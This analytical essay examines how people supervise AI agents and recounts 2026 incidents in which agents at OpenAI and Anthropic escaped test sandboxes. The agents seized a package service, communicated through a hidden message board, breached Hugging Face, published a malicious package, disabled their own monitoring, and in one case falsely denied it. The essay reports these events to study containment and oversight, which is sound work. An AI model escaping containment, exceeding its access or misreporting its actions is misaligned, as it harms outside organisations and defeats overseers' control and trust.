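In ordinary use, people rarely refuse an agent's requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and by August Anthropic put the figure at 97 per cent. Users may have become less careful, but newer models may also have made fewer objectionable requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether the two figures cover the same kinds of users and prompts.

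Approving 97 per cent of requests would be sensible if at least 97 per cent were harmless, which seems likely. Anthropic itself thinks most prompts are for safe, routine commands. As part of its case that users are inattentive, it points out that they reject 39 per cent of the plans an agent presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. The gap between rejecting 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of commands is only weak evidence about how closely people read commands, because plans are easier to disagree with. A plan is written in ordinary language and can differ in many ways from what the user had in mind. A user may also reject a decent plan to get a better one.

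Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts. At ten seconds each, 200 prompts would take 33 minutes. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that this defeats the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In their survey of 107 software practitioners, 48 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them, and 21 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Few testers in Anthropic's experiment caught the dangerous command, which is hard to explain if nearly half of developers read prompts carefully, though the two groups were different people.

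Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing the agent to run certain shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Such a rule can be harmless if it covers, say, a program that formats code. But Anthropic counts 5 per cent who allow any command, and another 43 per cent who allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter rule allows nearly everything in practice, because a Python program can delete files or send them to another computer. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule allowed nearly everything, or of the users who wrote rules, in which case about half did.

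Sixty-two per cent of users had either switched off permission checks, a drastic step, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, a fairly mild one. Twenty-five per cent of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, which is a clearer figure because it covers only the drastic step. Users can hardly have misunderstood what they were doing, since the command for it is called "dangerously-skip-permissions".

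Anthropic calls this setting bypass mode, but a hobbyist who uses it isn't breaking anyone's rule. Some users will also have had other protection, such as a sandbox. Three of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they paid less attention to prompts when the agent was working in a controlled environment, which is reasonable if the sandbox is secure. So not all of that 25 per cent is reckless, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of these sessions ran in a sandbox.

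There is some evidence that harmful actions get past manual approval in real projects as well. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Some of the harmful actions may also have run under a standing rule, without anyone clicking "approve" at the time.

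### Neglect or a change of method

Experienced users hand over more control. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. They also interrupted the agent more. Users with around ten sessions did so in 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 per cent. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

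Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse a step instead, while users who let the agent run have to step in when something goes wrong. On this view, effective supervision depends on a person being in a position to intervene, and requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anything safer.

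Reading an agent's finished changes once is arguably a better use of half an hour than reading 200 commands, because software is easy to check afterwards. A developer can run the tests, compare versions and undo most mistakes. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69 per cent of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while the agents are working, and 74 per cent said they review the agent's changes by hand.

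But Anthropic's figures don't show that individual users changed their habits. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging about five a day, and may have preferred automatic approval from the beginning. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that part of the shift may come from the product's default settings, which start everyone with manual approval.

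In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). Another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also commonly interrupted because they had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have done that.

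Developers describe their own supervision in a similar way. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Respondents were more likely to say they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading the wrong way (65 per cent) than because it is about to run a risky or destructive command (34 per cent).

Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who give agents more freedom make up for it by looking harder at the requests they still receive or by using more safeguards. In 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action the researchers tested, developers who gave agents more freedom also approved more without close review. They also ran 110 tests for a link between freedom and the use of particular safeguards, and none was significant. Careful review of the code didn't carry over to actions either.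 Among developers who said they carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

These are answers to a questionnaire, though people don't usually exaggerate their own carelessness. The researchers discarded most of the 583 submissions, many because the person had finished implausibly fast.

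Of the seven kinds of action in the survey, developers were most likely to approve access to the internet, outside services or connected tools without close review, which is a particular problem for containment. Thirty-six per cent often did so, compared with 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Only 20 per cent of respondents logged or audited what their agents did, and a developer can't tell from the finished code whether the agent sent a file elsewhere while working.

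Letting an agent run and correcting it afterwards looks like a real way to supervise the quality of its work, and perhaps a better one, but for containment it looks much closer to neglect. Claude Code's median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes. Somebody watching a long run may notice that the agent has been rewriting the wrong module for ten minutes. They are much less likely to notice a command that uploads a file in one second, and interrupting the agent afterwards won't undo the upload.

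### Warnings that people heed

Security researchers had a similar argument about browser warnings, and the evidence turned out to be less gloomy than many of them expected. The early results were discouraging, though. In *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009), 100 people in a laboratory saw certificate warnings as they tried to open the websites of their bank and a university library. With both Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, 90 per cent continued to the bank's site. For the library, 95 per cent continued with Firefox 2 and 100 per cent with Internet Explorer 7. Firefox 3 had a redesigned warning that took more effort to dismiss, and 55 per cent of its users continued to the bank and 60 per cent to the library. In the team's earlier online survey of 409 people, fewer than half had said they would continue past such warnings.

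Other researchers repeated the laboratory study and also found that most people ignored the warnings. But more than 40 per cent of their participants said the laboratory had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. In an earlier experiment, 57 people logged in to a bank, and 53 per cent of them clicked through the warning. Among those using their own passwords, only 36 per cent did. The test setting may have influenced Anthropic's testers too. If real stakes reduced approvals of the dangerous command in the same proportion, the rate would fall from 86 per cent to about 59. There is no reason to expect exactly that proportion, but the calculation gives some idea of how large a laboratory's effect can be.

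*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used field data that Firefox and Chrome collect from consenting users, covering more than 25 million warnings over about two months. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Invalid certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded each of the six warnings except Chrome's certificate warning, which is also the one most like a permission prompt. Warnings about malicious software and phishing were almost always right, but certificate warnings were often false alarms caused by badly configured sites. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit.

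Akhawe and Felt also found signs of habituation within Chrome's certificate warnings. The most common error caused 56 per cent of the warnings, and users clicked through those 82 per cent of the time. Warnings about expired certificates were about a third as common. Users clicked through them 57 per cent of the time and took longer to do so. Requiring extra clicks did little to stop people, apparently because they decide once and then click as often as they have to. Of the Firefox users who had made the first two clicks needed to get past a certificate warning, 84 per cent also made the third.

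In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues rewrote Chrome's SSL warning in plain language, made the safe choice a bright blue button, and hid the unsafe choice behind a link marked "Advanced". After Google released the new version, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37 to 62 per cent, because the design made it obvious which button Google wanted people to press. The team had also hoped that people would understand the warning better, but reported that they had failed. Understanding stayed low for their wording and for every other browser's.

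This approach is hard to apply to permission prompts. A browser can always recommend turning back because the user loses only a web page. An agent that always recommended refusal would nearly always be wrong and would never finish the task, and users would soon learn to ignore the recommendation. The prompt would have to recommend refusal only for dangerous commands, which an automated check could identify first.

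People say they pay more attention when a request looks unusual. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77 per cent said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 per cent at requests they didn't expect. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the computer's whole C drive. When an agent asks to delete something, this interviewee asks why and, if there is a good reason, does it by hand. Prompts ought to work this way, but people can notice an unusual request only if they read it, and after fifty harmless ones they may have stopped reading.

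### From ordinary developers to frontier researchers

None of these studies looked at researchers at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Those researchers know more about what can go wrong, and their colleagues and security teams may notice if it does. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31 per cent of respondents said they are more careful with permissions at work than on personal projects. A researcher guarding an unreleased model is probably more attentive than a paid tester in somebody else's test environment.

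Expertise doesn't reliably make people more careful. Akhawe and Felt assumed that people who use Linux or experimental browsers tend to have more technical skill. Linux users clicked through Firefox's phishing warnings 35 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for Windows users, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. People who used experimental versions of Chrome clicked through its malware warnings more than twice as often as people on the standard version. The pattern did not hold for every warning. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may feel more confident or find warnings patronising.

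Knowing the risks doesn't seem to ensure close review either. Among the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. Heavy users hear about more problems and also approve more, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than the others did for six of the seven kinds of action.

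The same paper describes a survey of 448 Microsoft developers. They would accept less autonomy from AI when they were responsible for the outcome, and more when the task was demanding. Developers with more AI experience and a greater tolerance for risk also accepted more. Frontier researchers are responsible for their results, but they also do demanding work and have about as much experience with AI as anybody, so it's not clear from the survey whether they would accept more autonomy or less.

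A little evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where the average number of times staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this as good news, and it is good for productivity. Outside users, by contrast, interrupted more as they gained experience, but that measure counts interrupted turns rather than interventions per session. Staff may also have intervened less because a better agent needs fewer corrections. Still, if people stop intervening because the work succeeds, they will intervene least with the most capable models, for which containment matters most.

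Anthropic's staff also catch some bad actions themselves. To test auto mode, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In some, the employee refused the action, and in others somebody flagged it only afterwards. Anthropic doesn't say how many there were of each kind.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI models, received non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about how they use and monitor agents internally. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter's account of the findings, describes the agents as working autonomously, "with broad permissions", on the research and infrastructure behind the next models. This roughly matches the habits of ordinary developers. However, the account gives no rate, and the companies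 could redact information or quietly drop out. Broad permissions may also have been company policy, in which case staff were not bypassing anything.

For containment, the settings that users choose may be a better guide than the experiment. Approving a bad command at the fifty-first prompt is a lapse that an attentive researcher might avoid. Opening up a sandbox to get a run finished is a deliberate choice, closer to starting a session with the checks off. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with them off, though presumably most had much less at stake. At Anthropic the comparison is already somewhat out of date, because auto mode is now the default for its staff too. They see far fewer prompts that they could approve carelessly, and more depends on what the automated check lets through and who is allowed to turn it off.

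## Incidents at AI developers in 2026

Most of the evidence so far comes from ordinary developers. In 2026 several frontier developers disclosed that their own models had escaped test environments and got into other organisations' computers. The two fullest accounts, from OpenAI and Anthropic, describe some of what staff did before and during the incidents. Because these are case histories, written mainly by the companies involved, they can show how containment lapses at such a company but not how often it happens.

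### How OpenAI set up the test

The best-documented incident happened in July 2026, when agents at OpenAI were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. The agents got out of their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to look for the test's answers. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage.

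In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The environment had one deliberate opening, which gave agents access to the software packages they needed. The sandbox could contact Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran inside its research network, and Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet. OpenAI later explained in a technical report that some work needed packages or browsing, and that its controls "balanced security and utility" as it understood the threat at the time.

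OpenAI's use of an internal package service was careful by ordinary standards. It spared researchers most of the trouble of an air gap and was much stricter than open access, but it made the isolation depend on the service having no flaw that an agent could exploit. According to The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack*, the early disclosures suggested that the sandbox's design was not the problem, because OpenAI had deliberately given the agents access to the service. OpenAI's later report partly supports this. On 9 July two agents took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. When one of them tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's network controls stopped it, but it then got out through the package service.

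OpenAI had also given many research workloads the same credential for the service. Agents on unrelated tasks could therefore leave files where other agents would find them, and they communicated this way without having to bypass any controls. Separate credentials with narrower rights would have made this harder, but someone would have had to issue and manage them.

OpenAI deliberately left other safeguards off. It runs these evaluations without its classifiers, the automated filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking. That was hard to avoid, since the filters would have flagged the test itself. OpenAI also left out the instructions that tell its commercial agents to stay within bounds, and the "auto-review" system, in which another model checks an agent's riskier actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside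 their task fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used its commercial set-up and instructions. Leaving out the instructions and auto-review is still defensible, because the test was meant to measure the models' maximum ability, and an agent that holds back may score below it.

That argument doesn't apply to monitoring, because a monitor that only reads what a model writes has no effect on the score. OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on many of its most advanced training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. Its only explanation is that the work had historically focused on coding agents rather than research workloads.

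OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident, when it knew what to look for. The alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and staff already had much more than a day's warning.

Two other choices by OpenAI put more strain on the barriers. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI left in the 198 that none of its models had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can, and agents became more likely to start probing the sandbox the longer they worked.

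### Eight weeks of warnings

In training runs in May, some agents couldn't finish their tasks because they couldn't access a file they needed. They began leaving notes in the package service asking other agents for the files, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet through the service. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that the rules didn't allow. OpenAI doesn't say whether the team told anyone else.

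Training continued, and the research model that later led the attack on Hugging Face was in training while the message board and the connection were available. Training rewards a model for finishing its task, so it also rewarded some agents that finished by cheating. When OpenAI reviewed one of the runs that had produced the model, it found that as the run went on, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and shared data they weren't supposed to share. Each week in which nobody intervened probably made the next week riskier, which a calculation would miss if it assumed the same risk each time researchers skipped a containment measure.

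On 27 June a security tool warned OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, whose agents were using the package service to post messages and move through the network. OpenAI says the on-call staff "advised" that there was no need to stop the run, which leaves open who made the final decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the staff determined this themselves.

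Neither account gives the staff's reasons. Babcock and his co-authors predicted in 2017 that developers would ignore tripwires that seemed to be giving false alarms, but these responders didn't think the alarm was false. They found out what was happening and judged that it could continue. One possible reason is that models are supposed to hack in ExploitGym, so signs of hacking may look like the test working as intended. Another is that stopping a run disrupts work immediately and somebody has to justify it, while the harm from letting it continue is uncertain. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run, which suggests the rules were not clear enough in June.

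Stopping the run might not have prevented the breach, which came from later runs and involved different flaws. But a closer look would probably have shown that agents had taken administrator rights over the package service the evening before. They kept those rights for more than a week.

The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised user and other signs of a break-in. They then took the service offline, eight days after the first security alert. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaws it knew about. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

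OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand how important the agents' communication was. But one team had seen the board in May, and the on-call staff had identified it in June. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA. Without the earlier observations, the crash looked like a break-in through a particular flaw, so fixing the flaw was a sensible response. Those observations made the crash look more like the work of agents that would keep searching for a way out.

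OpenAI says in its defence that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents got past it by combining previously unknown flaws. This is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI left a known flaw unfixed, but a weaker defence of the restart. By 7 July staff knew that agents had found one unknown flaw in the package service, so they had reason to expect that the agents might find another. OpenAI could have disconnected the service from the sandboxes altogether, as it did on 20 July, although this would have delayed some of the research that needed packages.

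Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had been in its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July another alert inside OpenAI led responders to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July the two companies compared evidence and realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

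The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, citing a Reuters timeline, reported that at least a week passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's discovery that its models were responsible. OpenAI's later report says staff first saw signs in late May, which makes the gap about eight weeks. The company accepts that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

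### What employees had warned about

Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes emails that two employees sent to executives months before the breach. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures afterwards.

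The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had used "increasingly aggressive training methods in its race against Anthropic", as quoted in Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*. According to the newspaper, early tests had shown that the model lacked safeguards against plans to get around the limits of its test environment, and somebody had warned OpenAI of a possible "breakaway hacking incident". Staff were reportedly "unsurprised" when one happened.

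According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them, and acknowledged that it needs to improve faster. The summary also quotes Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, who said OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a laboratory that had grown extremely fast and cared more about beating its competitors than about strengthening its infrastructure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety policies, blamed both poor controls and careless training, but thought other AI companies were not much better.

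The employees are anonymous, and their account may be one-sided. News reports also favour warnings that came true, and staff at a large company probably send many worried emails about problems that never happen. But the New York Times saw the messages, and OpenAI has since confirmed their most important factual claim, that its monitors did not cover these evaluations. The remaining dispute is mostly about why the monitors did not cover them.

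If the executives' reply was as reported, competitive pressure had a fairly direct effect. In the theory above, a release date makes individual engineers less willing to accept delay. But at OpenAI, senior managers seem to have weighed the delay themselves, and an engineer who followed every company rule would still have run the test without monitoring.

### The open connection in Anthropic's tests

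OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day when it found the first suspicious cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations.

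All three incidents took place in test environments built by Irregular, a contractor that runs security evaluations. Claude's instructions said the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection.

In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company of the same name instead. It did this in four runs and got access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

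Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and had missed some that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to examine, which turned up no further cases as serious as the four.

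Six of the 141,006 runs were harmful, or about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor measure of how well the containment worked, because it includes only runs in which a model did serious harm, rather than all runs with an open connection. A model that solves its exercise inside the sandbox has no reason to look for a way out, so its run doesn't reveal the fault. Some version of this fault seems to have existed from January to July, and the tests must have appeared to be running normally for most of that time.

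According to Anthropic, either company could have caught the problem by testing every route to the internet before the evaluations began, watching the logs while the models were working, or reviewing the transcripts and network records more thoroughly afterwards. Trying to load a public web page from inside the sandbox takes a minute, though checking every possible route takes longer. The runs in the four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching would have had plenty of time to notice. As at OpenAI, the models ran without the usual monitoring.

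Each of the two companies could have assumed that the other had checked. Rasmussen described something similar among the departments involved in the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster. Neither company has published enough about the misunderstanding to show whether they made this assumption.

Anthropic emphasised that OpenAI's models broke out by exploiting an unknown flaw, while its own models used an open path. But that means Anthropic had the weaker barrier, since OpenAI's took at least some skill to defeat. On the other hand, OpenAI's staff had more reason to know that something was wrong. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that its own staff saw a warning and carried on.

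Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It later withdrew part of that assessment after finding that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. It still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Anthropic's investigation also gives a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's estimate of what monitoring would have done. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had reasoned that everything was simulated and the monitor accepted this. A different set of monitors, designed to block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

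### When testers allow access, and when agents take it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, reported an incident from one of its own tests of Mythos 5, in which it deliberately gave the model internet access. Anthropic plans a separate analysis of the incident.

OpenAI had a smaller case of this kind in May, separate from the leak through the package service. Some of its training experiments had approved internet access through a controlled service. The network worked as intended, but agents in those experiments found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Without authorisation, the agents used the tokens to search for a file and later to create material on the site. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July breach.

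Deliberately giving a model internet access during a test can be the right choice. Some abilities only show up on live websites, and a tester who never allows access may underestimate a model that customers will soon connect to the internet. Anthropic has asked for a wider discussion of how to weigh this realism against the risk. But someone who opens the network for a test needs to decide separately which sites the agent may write to and who will monitor it. The AISI and OpenAI cases suggest that people can easily treat approval of the connection as if it settled both questions.

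Google and Meta have also disclosed that their systems left test environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge, according to 杨. The summary doesn't give the causes, so it doesn't show whether anyone at either company had relaxed a containment measure, ignored an alarm or made a mistake.

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which AI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. No person seems to have chosen to skip a safety measure in either case. One of the agents then falsely denied weakening the monitoring. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

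People had still decided earlier to give the agents enough access to change the monitoring, though they may not have seen this as a decision about containment. An engineer who asks an agent to clean up a configuration or get a failing job to run wants to avoid giving detailed instructions, and broad permissions make this possible. One instruction replaces the fifty or so small approvals that a person might once have given, and the agent decides what it covers. Training staff to respect safety rules would do little about this. Preventing agents from changing their own monitoring would be a more direct remedy.

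### Which kind of skipping each case was

The table sorts these decisions by the scheme introduced earlier.

| Decision or event | Kind |
|---|---|
| OpenAI connects the package service to the sandbox | Authorised exception |
| OpenAI runs the evaluation without production safeguards | Authorised exception |
| OpenAI doesn't extend its monitors to these evaluations | Never adopted |
| OpenAI continues training after a team sees disallowed internet access in May | Carrying on after an alarm |
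| On-call staff advise on 27 June against stopping the run | Carrying on after an alarm |
| OpenAI restarts evaluations on 7 July | Carrying on after an alarm, with partial repairs |
| Anthropic and Irregular leave the internet connection open | Misconfiguration |
| Neither company checks the connection or watches the runs live | Never adopted |
| AISI gives Mythos 5 internet access for a test | Authorised exception |
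| Agents at OpenAI weaken its monitoring | None, since no person chose it |
| Google's and Meta's incidents | Unclear |

Some of these labels are debatable. The missing monitors at OpenAI may have been an oversight or a choice, depending on the employees' emails. If executives read the warnings and decided that release dates mattered more, they knowingly rejected the monitors. If the emails were about some other part of the testing, perhaps nobody had thought about these evaluations. Either way, OpenAI already had the monitors and used them elsewhere, so the work of building them can't have been the main obstacle, though running them on more workloads would still have taken computing power and staff time.

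The restart on 7 July is also a mixed case, because OpenAI had stopped the work and fixed the flaws it understood. An organisation that had to rule out every unknown flaw before restarting would never run an evaluation. The restart still belongs with the ignored alarms, mainly because other people in the company already knew that the agents had been communicating and reaching the internet, and the repairs did not address either as a general problem.

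None of the published accounts describes a clear case of researchers bypassing containment, which is surprising because ordinary developers often switch off permission checks. One explanation is that researchers at frontier developers seldom need to break the rules because the company has already relaxed them. OpenAI gave its agents access to a package service and allowed its testers to run tests without safeguards. Vaughan found much the same at NASA, where staff seldom needed to break rules that the agency had already relaxed.

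Another explanation is that company reports are unlikely to mention a bypass even if there was one. Anthropic says it follows a "blameless postmortem culture", which means looking for faults in systems rather than for someone to blame. OpenAI's report is mainly about technical lessons, and the company was still reviewing how its staff had responded. Both practices are reasonable, since people are more willing to report mistakes if they don't expect punishment. But the reports cover package services in detail and include very little about why a particular person let a run continue. The companies also have some interest in describing a lapse as a misconfiguration, which sounds less culpable than a choice.

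### What disclosure leaves out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, argues that the public was lucky to learn of the incident, and that OpenAI probably felt forced to disclose it because Hugging Face had already gone public. OpenAI might have disclosed it anyway, since its own security tool raised the alert on 19 July and the company notified Hugging Face the next day. But the two investigations were connected in large part because the stolen credentials matched, and Hugging Face had already done its share of the investigating by then.

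Anthropic searched for intrusions because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Of the three organisations in its first report, Anthropic had reached two, and neither had noticed the intrusions. Without the Hugging Face incident, the faulty connection might have lasted months longer, and the earlier break-ins might never have been discovered.

The published cases are therefore only those in which a model did something serious and somebody found out. The public knows about OpenAI's decisions in May and June only because a breach followed. If the agents had given up on 10 July, people outside the company would probably never have heard that on-call staff had let a suspicious run continue. Staff at OpenAI and elsewhere may have made many similar decisions that ended without harm.

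Good decisions are just as hard to see. If on-call staff at these companies stopped 50 suspicious runs in the first half of 2026, those runs would have caused no breach and probably no public report. So we can't work out from these cases what share of alarms people ignore. The known alarm that OpenAI staff let pass could have been one of two alarms or one of two hundred, and the first would reflect much worse on how OpenAI worked.

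Some kinds of skipping are also more likely than others to leave evidence outside the developer's systems. A model that breaks into another company's servers leaves evidence in records the developer doesn't control. A researcher who copies model weights onto a spare machine, or plugs a cable into an isolated computer for an afternoon, usually leaves evidence only inside the developer's systems. Most of the public incidents involve network access, but this doesn't show that companies handle the other measures better.

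OpenAI's account is long but has gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted what the company had still not disclosed. Lovely (2026), in *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control*, complained that outsiders did not know what it had meant in practice for agents to take control of a cluster of research servers. The missing information that matters most to the question of whether researchers skip containment measures is why OpenAI's staff thought the run could continue on 27 June, what the team that saw the internet access in May did next, and who approved the restart and what they knew.

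A developer that has never searched its records for incidents has none to disclose. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and the company had to scan hundreds of millions of transcripts to get some assurance that there were no others as serious. A company that hasn't kept its transcripts can't run such a search, so its public record will look cleaner than Anthropic's.

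## Company security rules and the delays companies have accepted

Companies choose what to disclose about an incident, but anyone can compare this year's version of a published safety policy with last year's. A promise in the policy has little effect on a company until the company has a model dangerous enough to trigger it. Evidence of how much expense and delay the company will accept comes from how it rewords the promise as that point approaches and what work it stops afterwards.

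### Protecting model weights from theft

The usual yardstick for the security of model weights comes from RAND, an American research institute. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels (SL), according to the strongest attackers each should stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets
- SL3: criminal gangs and insiders
- SL4: most routine operations by the most capable state hackers
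- SL5: most of those hackers' top-priority operations

The attacker at SL1 is roughly one hobbyist with $1,000 and a few days. At SL5, it is about a thousand people with years to work and up to $1 billion. RAND identified 38 distinct ways to attack, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, but a misconfiguration in test environments that Irregular later built left an internet connection open, and Anthropic's models found it.

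The levels are about theft, but many of the same measures would stop a model from copying itself out. They would do less to stop an agent from misusing an approved connection without copying its weights, as agents did at OpenAI in July.

SL5 would take away much of the freedom that some researchers are used to. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo reproduces attacks from the RAND list, including planted portable devices, bribery, extortion, job applicants working for someone else, and outside code that a company adds to its own. To defend against all of these, a company would probably keep the weights on an isolated network, ban phones and drives near it, vet researchers much as an intelligence agency does, and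 inspect every package before it went in.

Research know-how is even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. Protecting it therefore means restricting what researchers tell each other, which could slow their work more than an isolated network would.

The time needed to reach SL5 is the best public guide to how demanding it would be. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls and aims for this level of security by 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing, because companies have to plan these years ahead. It also calls for standards that interfere with productive work as little as possible, which is sensible if researchers will put only limited effort into security.

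Nevo doubts that market forces alone will get companies to this level, although companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. A company that loses its weights bears only part of the harm that a thief could do with them, which is the problem of the researcher and the 20-minute rule on a larger scale.

### Anthropic's footnote

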